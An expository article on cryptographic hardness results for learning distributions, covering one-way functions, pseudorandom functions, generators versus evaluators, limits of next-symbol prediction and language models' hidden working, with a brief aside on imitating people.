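# Cryptographic limits on learning to sample from or evaluate a distribution

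## What it means to learn a distribution efficiently

Distribution learning means working out a probability distribution from samples of it. Statisticians have long studied how many samples this takes, and computer scientists added the question of how much computing time it takes. Fast algorithms exist for some families of distributions but not for others, provided that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Under this assumption, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) proved in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* that some distributions can be sampled with a short computation but cannot be learned from samples by any efficient algorithm.

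Learning in this sense requires more than recognition. De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, in *Learning from satisfying assignments*, give the example of a baby, who hears almost only correct utterances, though these are a tiny fraction of the sounds a person could make. The baby has learned the language once it can produce new correct utterances.

### Distributions over strings

Text, images and records of conversations can all be encoded as bits, so the theory deals with distributions over strings of n bits. Such a distribution gives each of the 2ⁿ possible strings a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. At n = 300 there are more strings than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can store an arbitrary distribution of that size as a table or estimate it entry by entry.

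The theory therefore starts from a distribution class, a family of distributions that the learner knows in advance and that contains the unknown target. One class holds all the distributions that come from tossing n coins with unknown biases. A far larger one holds every distribution that a circuit of at most n³ logic gates can output when given random bits. The class must be restricted in some way, and *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) explains why for the related problem of learning a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples. If a fresh coin toss decided every label, the data would contain no pattern to learn, and a learner with limited time must also assume that the rule is not too complex. The same goes for distributions. The learner's data are independent samples from the target, which means that no draw influences another.

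An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size n, such as n² or n⁵. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is therefore not efficient. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) defines a quantity as negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. So 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. An efficient algorithm can repeat an attempt only polynomially many times, which is too few to raise a negligible chance of success to a useful one. Both definitions describe behavior as n grows, so strictly speaking neither applies to a problem of one fixed size, where one has to count the steps instead.

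### How far a model is from the truth

Total variation distance is one of two standard measures of the error. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and it equals half the sum, over all strings, of the absolute differences in probability. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and a model assigns heads a probability of 0.5, the distance is 0.4.

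The other measure comes from log loss. When a string x occurs, the log loss of a model M is −log₂ M(x), so an outcome that the model held unlikely costs many bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the true distribution D to the model is

KL(D‖M) = Σ D(x) log₂ (D(x) / M(x)),

with the sum running over all strings x. The coin shows how the two are related. The model loses exactly 1 bit on every toss, since −log₂ 0.5 = 1 whichever way the coin lands. The true distribution loses about 0.152 bits on heads and 3.322 bits on tails, an average of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits. This average is the coin's entropy, and no model can beat it in the long run. The model's excess log loss is therefore 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits per toss. The KL formula gives 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.763 − 0.232, which is again about 0.53.

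This holds for every pair of distributions. For any string, −log₂ M(x) = log₂(D(x)/M(x)) − log₂ D(x), and averaging both sides over D shows that expected log loss equals KL divergence plus entropy. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, turns any model into an actual code, and Mazor and colleagues show that the expected length of the encoded message is at most the entropy plus the KL divergence plus 2 bits. A record of 1,000 tosses of the coin takes at most 471 bits on average with the correct model and at least 1,000 with the fair-coin model.

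KL divergence is not symmetric (swapping the coin and the model gives about 0.74 bits), and it is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that can happen. It is a stricter measure than total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance; for the coin, the bound is 0.43 and the true distance is 0.4. The converse is false, because a model that wrongly rules out a single one-in-a-billion string can be extremely close in total variation but still have infinite KL divergence.

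Language models train on log loss, summed over the successive tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text. Since the entropy of the source is fixed, lowering the loss is the same as lowering the KL divergence. The people training the model can measure its loss but not its KL divergence, because they don't know the source's entropy. For example, the fair-coin model has a loss of 1 bit per toss on the biased coin, and a perfect model has the same loss on a fair coin. Counting heads is an easy way to tell these two cases apart, but the hardness results concern sources for which no efficient algorithm can make the corresponding distinction.

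### The learning model of 1994

Kearns and colleagues adapted their definition from the "probably approximately correct" model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984 for learning yes-or-no rules. The learner knows the class and can draw independent samples from the unknown target D, each taking one time step. It also receives an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ. It must run in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ and, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis H with KL(D‖H) ≤ ε. The class is efficiently learnable if a single algorithm achieves this for every D in the class.

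The definition allows failure with probability δ because an unlucky learner may draw an unrepresentative sample. It allows an error of ε because exact correctness would require the learner to see even the rarest cases. A given ε can be compared with the error of the hypothesis that all strings are equally likely, which requires no learning and has a KL divergence of at most n bits.

The class of n independent biased coins is easy to learn efficiently. The learner counts heads and tails for each coin and adds one to each count, so that no outcome gets probability zero. The total KL divergence is the sum of the divergences for the individual coins, and on the order of n/ε samples bring its expected value down to ε.

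The hypothesis H is a circuit that either generates samples or computes probabilities, and the choice between the two matters a great deal. H need not resemble the process that produced the data. A proof that a class is hard to learn in this model therefore covers every form H could take, including neural networks and formats that nobody has invented yet, which makes it much stronger than a proof that one particular method fails.

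Such a proof concerns the time it takes to learn from the samples, which usually contain plenty of information. De and colleagues give a procedure for choosing among N candidate distributions, at least one of which lies within ε of the target in total variation. It finds a candidate within 6ε of the target, and the number of samples it needs grows only with the logarithm of N (and with 1/ε² and log 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure). Suppose that every distribution in a class has a description of one million bits. There are then at most 2 to the power of a million candidates, so for ε = 0.1 a hundred million samples would be enough, up to a constant factor. But the number of arithmetic operations grows with N², and no computer could perform that many. The procedure also needs the probability that each candidate gives to each sample, which can take a long time to compute.

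### One-way functions and what follows from them

A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute it, but any polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value. Multiplication is the usual example. Multiplying two large random primes takes a moment, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. The definition uses a random x because a function that is hard to invert on only a few inputs is useless for cryptography, where a user's secret will almost never be one of them.

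A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string of the same length. The output is not truly random, because a 128-bit seed yields at most 2¹²⁸ different outputs, a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings. A tester with unlimited time could detect this by trying every seed.

A pseudorandom function extends the idea to a whole table of values. Writing down the table of a truly random function from n-bit strings to n-bit strings takes n × 2ⁿ bits. A pseudorandom function can be computed from a short secret key, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell it from a random function, even if the algorithm can see the function's values at any inputs it chooses.

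If one-way functions, pseudorandom generators or pseudorandom functions exist, then all three do. A generator that stretches an n-bit seed to 2n bits is itself a one-way function, because every output has a seed, while a random 2n-bit string has one with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. An algorithm that could find seeds would therefore distinguish outputs from random strings. A pseudorandom function gives a generator if we use its key as the seed and list its values at 1, 2, 3 and so on. The opposite direction took years of work. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999), in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*, built a generator from an arbitrary one-way function, and Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, had already shown how to build pseudorandom functions from generators. By the version of the theorem in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time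 Dimension* (2024), a generator that adds a single bit exists exactly when there are generators whose seed length is any fixed fraction of the output length.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then they don't exist, because checking a proposed inverse is quick. The converse is unknown. P ≠ NP would guarantee only that some problems are hard on their worst inputs, whereas a one-way function must be hard to invert on random ones. Hiroka, Hsieh and Morimae (2025), in *Hardness of Quantum Distribution Learning and Quantum Cryptography*, still count the construction of one-way functions from P ≠ NP among the most central open problems in cryptography. Most cryptographers believe there is good evidence for one-way functions because many candidates have resisted attack. Håstad and colleagues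 name factoring, discrete logarithms, decoding problems from coding theory and the subset sum problem. Every hardness theorem about learning distributions that relies on one-way functions is still conditional on their existence.

### A person as a distribution

We can describe a person in the same terms. Let h be everything that someone has said, seen and heard up to now. The person then corresponds to the conditional distribution P(u | h) over their next utterance u, for every possible history h. This doesn't require people to be random, since the probabilities can instead reflect facts about the person that h leaves out.

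In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the algorithm copies, is a policy that gives a distribution over the next action for every history. The imitator tries to act according to the same distribution. Applied work has taken a similar form. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) uses log loss to further train GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, on one individual's answers to questions. The benchmark *TwinVoice* (2025) instead defines the target as the most probable response given a person's past posts or conversations and a new prompt, which is an easier target than the distribution. If someone says yes to an invitation 60% of the time, an imitator that always says yes has found the most likely reply, but its total variation distance from the person is 0.4 and its KL divergence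 is infinite.

The 1994 model fits imperfectly because it supplies independent samples, whereas a person lives through one history that nobody can rewind. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do without resets. Their imitator learns while it acts and hands the decision back to the demonstrator when its candidate models disagree. They prove that these requests become rare and that, with high probability, the imitator's distribution converges to the demonstrator's. Their only assumption about the demonstrator is that its policy belongs to a known countable class. In their toy example, with about half a million candidates, the imitator made roughly 490 requests in 32,768 steps. But the imitator keeps a weight for each candidate, so the method is an idealisation when the class is, for example, all programs that run in linear time. The selection procedure of De and colleagues is an idealisation for the same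 reason.

Another difference is that the 1994 definition concerns classes of distributions, while a person is an individual. Any single distribution with a small circuit is trivially learnable by an algorithm that ignores its samples and prints that circuit. Learning can be hard only when one algorithm must work for every member of a family, so we have to ask which family a person belongs to, given what the learner already knows. The broad candidate is the family of all efficiently samplable distributions. People plausibly belong to it, since a brain is a finite device that produces a sentence within seconds. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) likewise uses this family as the formal stand-in for the distributions that occur in practice. Kearns and colleagues proved that this family is hard to learn, so whatever makes people easier to learn than its worst members must be something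 more specific about them.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced systems trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. How far such an argument reaches seems to depend on how closely an efficient system can imitate. Suppose someone claims to have a polynomial-time predictor that matches a given person almost exactly. If one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time learning method fails on some efficiently samplable sources. Whether this refutes the claim or only narrows the grounds for making it depends partly on whether human behaviour contains anything that is hard to learn in the cryptographic sense.

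## Sampling, computing probabilities and predicting the next symbol

Kearns and colleagues allow two kinds of hypothesis, generators and evaluators. A generator for a distribution D is a polynomial-size circuit that turns uniformly random bits into a string distributed according to D. An evaluator is a polynomial-size circuit that takes a string and returns its probability under D. Language models are a third kind, next-symbol predictors, which take any beginning of a string and return the probability of each possible next symbol.

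We can use a next-symbol predictor both to sample and to compute probabilities. To sample, we draw the first symbol from the predicted distribution, append it, predict the next distribution and repeat until the string is complete. To compute a string's probability, we multiply the predicted probabilities of its symbols in turn, so the probability of 101 is P(1) × P(0 | 1) × P(1 | 10). Going the other way is harder. With an evaluator, we can find the probability of the next symbol by adding up the probabilities of all strings with the given beginning, but a 300-bit string whose first 10 bits are fixed has 2²⁹⁰ completions. With a generator, we can estimate that probability by running it until it produces the given beginning, which takes about 2¹⁰⁰ runs for a beginning of 100 random bits. Faster conversions exist for some distributions, but under standard assumptions none works for every distribution,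 and the same is true of converting a generator into an evaluator or an evaluator into a generator.

Predicting the next symbol is as hard as computing cumulative probabilities, meaning the total probability of all strings up to a given one in alphabetical order. Strings with the same beginning are consecutive in that order. Mazor and colleagues explain that the probability of a beginning is therefore the difference between two cumulative probabilities, and the chance of the next symbol is the ratio of the probabilities of two beginnings. An evaluator provides much less information because it gives the probability of only one string at a time.

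### Sampling without probabilities

Kearns and colleagues separated generators from evaluators with a simple kind of circuit. Each of its n output bits is the OR of at most k random input bits. Many outputs may share an input, which can make them depend on each other in complicated ways. To sample, we draw the input bits and compute the outputs.

Computing the probability of a given output is #P-hard once k is at least 3. #P is the class of problems that count solutions, where each solution is quick to check. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. The proof encodes a counting problem in the output string. The problem is to count the settings of some yes-or-no variables that satisfy every clause in a list, where the clauses have forms such as "x₁ or x₂". Even with clauses this short, the problem is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in #P. The circuit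 has one random input for each variable and one random switch for each pair of variables. For each pair, one output copies the switch, and another is the OR of the switch and the two variables.

In an output string whose OR bits are all 1, each pair whose switch is off must have at least one variable equal to 1, and this requirement is a clause. A pair whose switch is on imposes no requirement, so we can encode any list of such clauses by choosing the switches. With three variables there are three pairs, so each setting of the switches has probability 1/8. If the clauses are "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", five of the eight settings of the variables satisfy both, and the string has probability 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64. Anyone who can compute this probability can multiply it by 64 to get the number of settings that satisfy the clauses.

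Yet an efficient algorithm can learn these distributions exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, when k is fixed. A gate with three inputs outputs 0 one time in eight, so the learner can tell how many inputs a gate has from how often it outputs 0. It can likewise tell how many distinct inputs two gates have between them from how often both output 0. If two three-input gates are both 0 one time in 32, they have five distinct inputs and must share one. The learner applies this to small groups of gates to find how many inputs they share, then rebuilds the circuit gate by gate, up to the names of the inputs. With high probability the rebuilt circuit is equivalent to the true one, but the learner still has no efficient way to compute the probability of an arbitrary output. It has no efficient next-symbol predictor either, because a predictor could be used to compute those probabilities.

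The theorem concerns exact probabilities on the hardest strings. It doesn't rule out an evaluator that is nearly right on almost all strings that occur in practice, which would be enough for a low log loss.

The difficulty depends on the kind of gate. If we replace OR with parity, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, every output bit is either a fixed parity of earlier output bits or an independent fair coin toss. Kearns and colleagues give an algorithm that solves linear equations to find out which bits are which. Its hypothesis is in effect a next-symbol predictor, so it can both generate samples and compute probabilities. A string that satisfies all the parity equations has probability 2^-k, where k is the number of coin tosses, and any other string has probability zero.

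In the OR-gate case an efficient evaluator probably doesn't exist. Kearns and colleagues also describe a class, which they call the "hidden coin", in which every distribution has an efficient evaluator that no learner can find. Each distribution has two large secret primes p and q, their public product N, a probability r and a number z that is not a square modulo N (no whole number squared leaves remainder z when divided by N). To produce a sample, the source picks a random number x and outputs N together with either x² modulo N, with probability r, or z·x² modulo N otherwise. Each sample therefore records a biased coin toss, and anyone who has the primes can read the result by checking whether the number is a square. For a suitable z, nobody knows an efficient way to check this without the primes, and the quadratic residue assumption is that there is none.

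The learner can still generate new samples. It stores everything it has seen, picks a stored number at random and multiplies it by the square of a fresh random number. A square times a square is a square, and z·x² times a square is again z times a square, so each new number carries the same hidden result as the stored one but is otherwise random. For instance, let N = 21 and z = 5. The squares (among numbers that share no factor with 21) are 1, 4 and 16, and z times these gives 5, 20 and 17. If the learner picks 17 from the store and the fresh random number is 2, the output is 17 × 4 = 68, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 21. Both 17 and 5 are in the second group, and the learner needs no information about which group 17 is in to produce 5.

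If the learner stores on the order of 1/ε² samples, the proportion of squares among them is within ε of r, and the new samples follow the true distribution almost exactly. The learner never finds out r, and under the quadratic residue assumption no efficient learner for this class can output a good evaluator.

This learner memorises its data, and its hypothesis grows as the required error ε shrinks. Kearns and colleagues conjecture that any efficiently learned generator for the class must grow in size as some power of 1/ε. If they are right, a source can be easy to imitate even though nobody can efficiently extract a short description of it from samples. By contrast, in Valiant's model for yes-or-no rules, any efficient learner can be converted into one whose hypothesis grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

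### Probabilities without sampling

Generating can also be harder than evaluating, unlike in the examples above. *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (Naor, 1996) gives a class of distributions for which an efficient learner can find an evaluator, but finding a generator that approximates the target is infeasible. Naor also proved that for some distributions the size of the hypothesis, whether evaluator or generator, must depend on the accuracy itself and not just on its logarithm. Kearns and colleagues had conjectured a result of this kind for their own class.

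Digital signatures show how evaluating a distribution can be easier than sampling from it. A signature scheme lets the holder of a secret key attach a short string to any message, and anyone can check that string against a public key. Suppose each message has exactly one valid signature, and the source picks a random n-bit message and outputs the public key, the message and its signature. One sample gives the learner the public key, which is enough to evaluate any string, because the probability is 2⁻ⁿ if the signature is valid and zero otherwise. But a good generator would have to produce valid signatures on messages that were not in the sample, which is forgery. Replaying the sample doesn't help, because a polynomial number of messages is a negligible fraction of the 2ⁿ possible ones.

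Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, proved that if some class of yes-or-no rules is hard to learn from labelled examples drawn from an efficiently samplable source, then some class of distributions is hard to learn to sample from. The class of distributions may be richer than the class of rules.

### A text written in an awkward order

In the signature and hidden-coin examples, the learner lacks a secret key, and the OR-gate distributions have no known evaluator. Prediction can fail even when there is no secret key and an evaluator is known. Let f be a publicly known one-way permutation on 256-bit strings, which is a one-way function that never maps two different inputs to the same output. Someone picks a random 256-bit string x and writes down f(x), followed by x.

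Sampling from this source is easy, since we only have to draw a uniformly random 256-bit x and output f(x) followed by x. It is also easy to compute the probability of a given 512-bit string. We apply f to the second half and compare the result with the first half. The probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶ if they match and zero otherwise. The entropy is 256 bits, because x is uniform and determines the whole text.

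A next-symbol predictor reads the text from left to right. The first half, f(x), is uniformly random because f is a permutation, so even a perfect predictor has a log loss of 1 bit on each of its 256 symbols. The second half, x, is determined by f(x), so the true distribution has no loss there. But an efficient predictor that matched this could be used to invert f. After giving it f(x), we could query the probability that the next bit is 1, which must be 0 or 1 and therefore equals the first bit of x. Appending that bit and repeating would recover x in 256 queries. If f hides every bit of x, an efficient predictor can do no better than chance on the second half and incurs another 256 bits of loss. Its total loss is about 512 bits, while the entropy of the distribution is 256 bits.

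The figure of 512 depends on f, because not every one-way function hides its whole input. For example, f might apply a one-way permutation to the first 128 bits of x and copy the other 128 unchanged. It would still be hard to invert, but a predictor could read half of x directly from f(x), and its total loss would be only 384 bits. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that holds for every one-way function secure against polynomial-size circuits. For inputs of n bits, the KL divergence from the true distribution is more than log₂ n bits once n is large. At n = 256, log₂ n is only 8.

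Their argument also gives a better bound under a stronger assumption. Suppose that a predictor has an average loss of L bits on x after reading f(x). A loss of L bits on a string means that the predictor gave it probability 2⁻ᴸ. Sampling a continuation from the predictor is therefore an attack on f that finds x with probability at least 2⁻ᴸ on average. If we assume that no feasible attack on f succeeds with probability above 2⁻¹⁷⁶, then L is at least 176 and the total loss is at least 432 bits.

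Mazor and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the gap can be proportional to the length of the text. In that case there is an efficiently samplable source that an efficient compression scheme encodes in exactly its entropy on average, while every efficient next-symbol predictor has an excess loss at least linear in the length. As Arnon and colleagues describe it, each text from the source is the output of a pseudorandom generator followed by its seed. The compression scheme can store only the seed and recompute the rest, but an efficient predictor cannot distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses.

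The compressor does better because it can read the whole text before writing anything. Mazor and colleagues prove that next-symbol prediction is equivalent, up to 2 bits, to compression that preserves alphabetical order, meaning that the codes sort in the same order as the texts. Arithmetic coding preserves this order, but a scheme that keeps only the seed does not, because texts with alphabetically close beginnings generally have unrelated seeds.

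Nothing in the f(x) example has to be learned, because the function is public, there is no secret key, and there is one known distribution rather than a family. Even if we wrote the code of f into the predictor and gave it unlimited training data, it would still have to do the work of finding x. Arnon and colleagues make the same point about their general result, which allows each step's circuit to be chosen with full knowledge of the target. If f is one-way, more data or better training would not close this gap, because a learner could output a generator for this distribution but no efficient next-symbol predictor exists.

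The difficulty comes entirely from writing f(x) before x. If x comes first, a simple program predicts the text as well as possible, losing 256 bits on x and nothing on f(x), which it computes from x. A model that may insert symbols anywhere can produce the original text by writing x and then inserting f(x) in front of it. Reordering doesn't always work, though. Arnon and colleagues show that no fixed order makes the output of a pseudorandom generator (without its seed) easy to produce symbol by symbol. They also construct a generator whose output an insertion model can produce, because the positions of the insertions are random. But if very hard one-way functions exist, there are efficiently samplable sources that insertion models can't produce if they carry no hidden memory from one insertion to the next.

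### Hashes and primes in ordinary text

Language models learn from text that people and programs wrote in whatever order was convenient. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives two examples of text that is easier to write than to predict. The internet probably contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. It also contains hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, each followed by its plaintext. Writing these lists only requires multiplying primes or running the hash function, but predicting them from left to right requires factoring the products or reversing the hashes.

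The plaintexts in such lists are seldom random. Suppose that each plaintext is one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely passwords and the hash is 256 bits long. The password determines the hash, so the pair has only 40 bits of entropy. A predictor that cannot search through the passwords incurs a loss of about 256 bits on the hash and then 40 on the password, or 296 in total. A dedicated computer could avoid the extra 256 bits by trying all 2⁴⁰ passwords, but a language model that does a limited amount of computation per symbol could not.

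Yudkowsky concluded that a predictor may need to be more capable than the source it predicts, and that "the task GPTs are being trained on is harder than being an actual human". Commenters objected that a task has a definite difficulty only when it comes with a required level of performance. Predicting internet text almost perfectly is clearly harder than functioning as a typical person, but every person would also fail at a task such as predicting their own sensory input perfectly. Yudkowsky accepted a narrower reading, that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

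The prime-number example supports the narrower reading well, because factoring ability comes in degrees. A model that can factor six-digit products has a lower loss than one that can't, and a model that can factor twelve-digit products has a lower loss still. Hashes of long random strings support it less well. If the hash is secure, no efficient predictor can do noticeably better on the plaintext than a model that treats it as random, so partial progress doesn't noticeably lower the loss. Pairs of hashes and plaintexts prove the more basic claim that generating a text and predicting it are different tasks, and that generating it can be far easier. But such pairs are rare, so an excess of a few hundred bits on each barely changes a model's average loss over a large body of text.

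### Puzzles followed by their solutions

These examples assume that a one-way function exists, which is a strong assumption, and a weaker one is enough to limit every standard language model. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) considered strings made of a logical formula followed by a setting of its variables that makes it true. One such string encodes "(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)" and then 1101, which sets A₁, A₂ and A₄ to true and A₃ to false. Each valid string has a weight that shrinks by a factor of three with each additional bit, and invalid strings have a weight of zero. These weights are easy to compute because checking whether a string is valid is quick.

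Predicting the first bit after the formula, however, is hard. Given a formula F, we can write a slightly longer formula with one extra variable at the front. The new formula is true if all its variables are 0, or if the extra variable is 1 and the others satisfy F, so it always has at least one solution. If F has s solutions, the first bit after the new formula is 1 with probability s/(s + 1), which is zero if F has no solution and at least one half otherwise. Even a single rough estimate of this probability would therefore decide whether F has a solution. Deciding this for arbitrary formulas is NP-complete, so an efficient prediction method would solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

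The theorem of Lin and colleagues allows the model different parameters for each text length, as long as their number grows only polynomially. The parameters may come from any amount of training or even from an oracle. Under the common assumption that polynomial-size parameters cannot make NP-complete problems solvable in polynomial time, no efficient next-symbol predictor gives positive probability to exactly the valid strings. A model that avoids zero probabilities, as ordinary language models do, will rank some impossible string at least as high as some possible one. Lin and colleagues also construct a distribution whose next-symbol probabilities no such model can approximate to within any constant factor, even if it uses randomness.

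Their result is weaker than the f(x) example in one respect, because it concerns the hardest formulas rather than typical ones. In their construction, all the strings of length n together have a weight of at most (2/3)ⁿ, so long formulas almost never turn up, and a predictor that fails on them might lose very little on average. In the f(x) example, where f(x) is written before x, every string has a hard beginning.

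Predicting the next symbol can also become hard when we condition on a property of the whole text. A program that writes x and then f(x) predicts its own text perfectly from left to right. But to produce only texts that end in a particular string y, it must begin with an input that f maps to y, so it has to invert f. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a more general result. If P ≠ NP, there are an efficient next-symbol model and an easily checked property such that no efficient next-symbol model gives positive probability to exactly those of the first model's texts that have the property. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes computing a model's next-token probabilities, which can be quick, from conditioning the model on a whole sequence, which can still be hard.

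### Hidden working

Many recent language models produce hidden working before their visible answer, which solves the problem of generation in the f(x) example. A model imitating the person in that example could pick a random x in its hidden working, compute f(x), write f(x) as the visible text and then copy out x. Its output would have exactly the right distribution.

Lin and colleagues analyse this kind of model, which they call a latent-variable autoregressive model. Its full output includes symbols that the reader never sees. They find that these hidden symbols make the model much more powerful if they come before the visible text, but add no power if they come after it. When the hidden symbols come first, the possible visible texts can form any set in NP, given suitable parameters, including sets that no polynomial-size evaluator could recognise. However, the probability of a visible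 text is then a sum over all the hidden sequences that could have led to it. There may be exponentially many of these, so the model may no longer evaluate probabilities efficiently, although it still generates text efficiently.

To measure how much hidden memory is needed, Arnon and colleagues study a sampler that rereads the visible text at every step and may also pass k private bits from one step to the next. They show that a sampler without private memory can approximate this one using roughly 2ᵏ times as much computation. Ten private bits multiply the work by about a thousand, so an efficient sampler can do without them. With 256 private bits the factor is about 10⁷⁷, which makes the construction useless. A model can therefore keep x in its hidden working when nobody could feasibly reconstruct x from the visible text alone.

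For the same reason, hidden working doesn't help when someone else has begun the text. Suppose a person has picked x and written f(x), and the model has to predict what comes next. The model doesn't have the person's x, and if it picks its own, that will almost certainly be the wrong one. It can use its hidden working to search for the right x, but a search of polynomial length is an efficient algorithm, so it will almost always fail because f is one-way. Only a superpolynomial amount of working could help, and then the predictor would no longer be efficient.

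Sealed bids also show the difference. On Monday a woman publishes the hash of her bid together with some random padding, and on Friday she reveals both. An imitator that plays her part all week can choose its own bid and padding, store them and reveal them on Friday, so its record of the week can have the same distribution as hers. An imitator that takes over on Wednesday, with her complete public record so far, cannot produce a bid and padding that match Monday's hash, and anyone can detect the failure by recomputing the hash.

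A claim that a program imitates a person almost exactly can therefore mean two things. The first is that the complete records the program generates from nothing have nearly the same distribution as the person's. The second is that the program gives nearly the right distribution for the person's next utterance after what the person has really said, which is how we defined a person as a distribution. A program with hidden working can achieve the first without the second. Log loss on human text measures the second, because the model predicts every symbol after a beginning that somebody else wrote.

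## Why pseudorandom functions give distributions that cannot be learned

A pseudorandom generator alone doesn't give a class of distributions that is hard to learn, even though no efficient test can distinguish its output from uniformly random bits. Suppose a published generator G stretches 128 random bits to a million, and a source produces each sample by running G on a fresh seed. There is only one such source, so a learner can ignore the samples and output the code of G.

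A source that chooses one seed at the start and keeps it is easy to learn, because it outputs the same million bits every time and one sample is enough to copy it. If the source instead cuts those bits into 1,000 blocks and outputs a random block with its number each time, the learner needs about 7,500 samples on average to see every block, and can then reproduce the source exactly.

A hard class therefore needs a secret key and more outputs that depend on it than any efficient learner can collect. A pseudorandom function has both, since a key of only 128 bits can determine its values at 2¹²⁸ inputs, and anyone with the key can quickly compute any of these values.

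### The tree construction

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali built such a function from any generator G that doubles the length of its seed. Applying G to a 128-bit key k gives 256 bits, which we split into a left half G₀(k) and a right half G₁(k). Each half looks like a fresh random string to anyone without the key, so it can be used as a new seed. Repeating this step for 128 levels produces a binary tree with the key at the root and 2¹²⁸ leaves. The bits of the input x give a path through the tree (0 for left, 1 for right), and f_k(x) is the leaf at the end of that path. With three levels, for example, f_k(101) = G₁(G₀(G₁(k))).

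Reaching one leaf takes one call to G per input bit, so the whole tree doesn't have to be built. *Lower Bounds on Black-Box Constructions of Pseudorandom Functions* (2026) mentions a variant in which the number of calls only has to grow slightly faster than log n. *Pseudorandom Functions in NC^1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) makes the tree shallower by reading several input bits at each level, and shrinks the seeds on the way down so that lower levels take less time. The aim is a function that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute, which would mean that hard distributions don't require long sequential computations.

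We can show that the leaves look random by replacing the tree's contents with truly random strings, one level at a time. An attacker who asks for q values of the function passes through at most q nodes on each level, so each replacement changes the results of at most q calls to G. An attacker who could notice the change could tell G's output from random bits. After all 128 levels are replaced, every value the attacker sees is truly random. The attacker's advantage (how much more often it answers "random" for a random function than for the real one) is therefore at most 128 × q times the best advantage against a single output of G. With about a million queries, that factor is 2²⁷. If no feasible test has an advantage above 2⁻⁸⁰ against G, then no feasible attacker making that many queries has an advantage above 2⁻⁵³ against the function.

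Dziembowski, Fabiański and colleagues (2026), in *Game Hopping in Lean*, had a computer check this argument for trees whose depth grows with the length of the key. To their knowledge, this was the first such check for trees whose depth isn't fixed in advance. Earlier work they cite formalized the construction for a tree of depth three. Their software doesn't verify that the attacks in the proof run in polynomial time, so a reader still has to check that by hand.

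### From a learner to an attack

For each n-bit key k, let D_k be the distribution of a uniformly random n-bit string x followed by f_k(x), where f_k is a pseudorandom function. Kearns and colleagues prove (Theorem 17) that if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn the class of distributions generated by polynomial-size circuits. This class includes the distributions D_k, and the proof shows they are hard to learn by turning a successful learner into an attack on the pseudorandom function.

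The attacker first asks for the values of f_k at any inputs it chooses. It then names a new input x and receives f_k(x) and a random string of the same length, in random order. It succeeds if it identifies f_k(x). Guessing succeeds half the time, and Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved that a function is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient attacker does noticeably better.

Suppose that some efficient learner can output a generator H whose KL divergence from the target is at most ℓ bits. The attacker draws random inputs, queries f_k on each, and gives the resulting pairs to the learner. These pairs are samples from D_k, so the learner outputs such an H. The attacker then runs H once to get a pair (x, y). If x is new, the attacker names it as the exam input and picks y if y is one of the two strings. In all other cases it guesses.

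The attack succeeds if H often produces a correct pair, meaning one with y = f_k(x). D_k has an entropy of n bits, so the average log loss of H on correct pairs is at most n + ℓ. If the loss were the same on every pair, H would give each a probability of at least 2 to the power −(n + ℓ). There are 2ⁿ correct pairs, so H would output one of them with probability at least 2 to the power −ℓ. Uneven losses can only raise this total, by Jensen's inequality. Memorised pairs hardly affect the bound because they are a negligible fraction of all correct pairs, so H must also give enough probability to new pairs to keep its average loss low.

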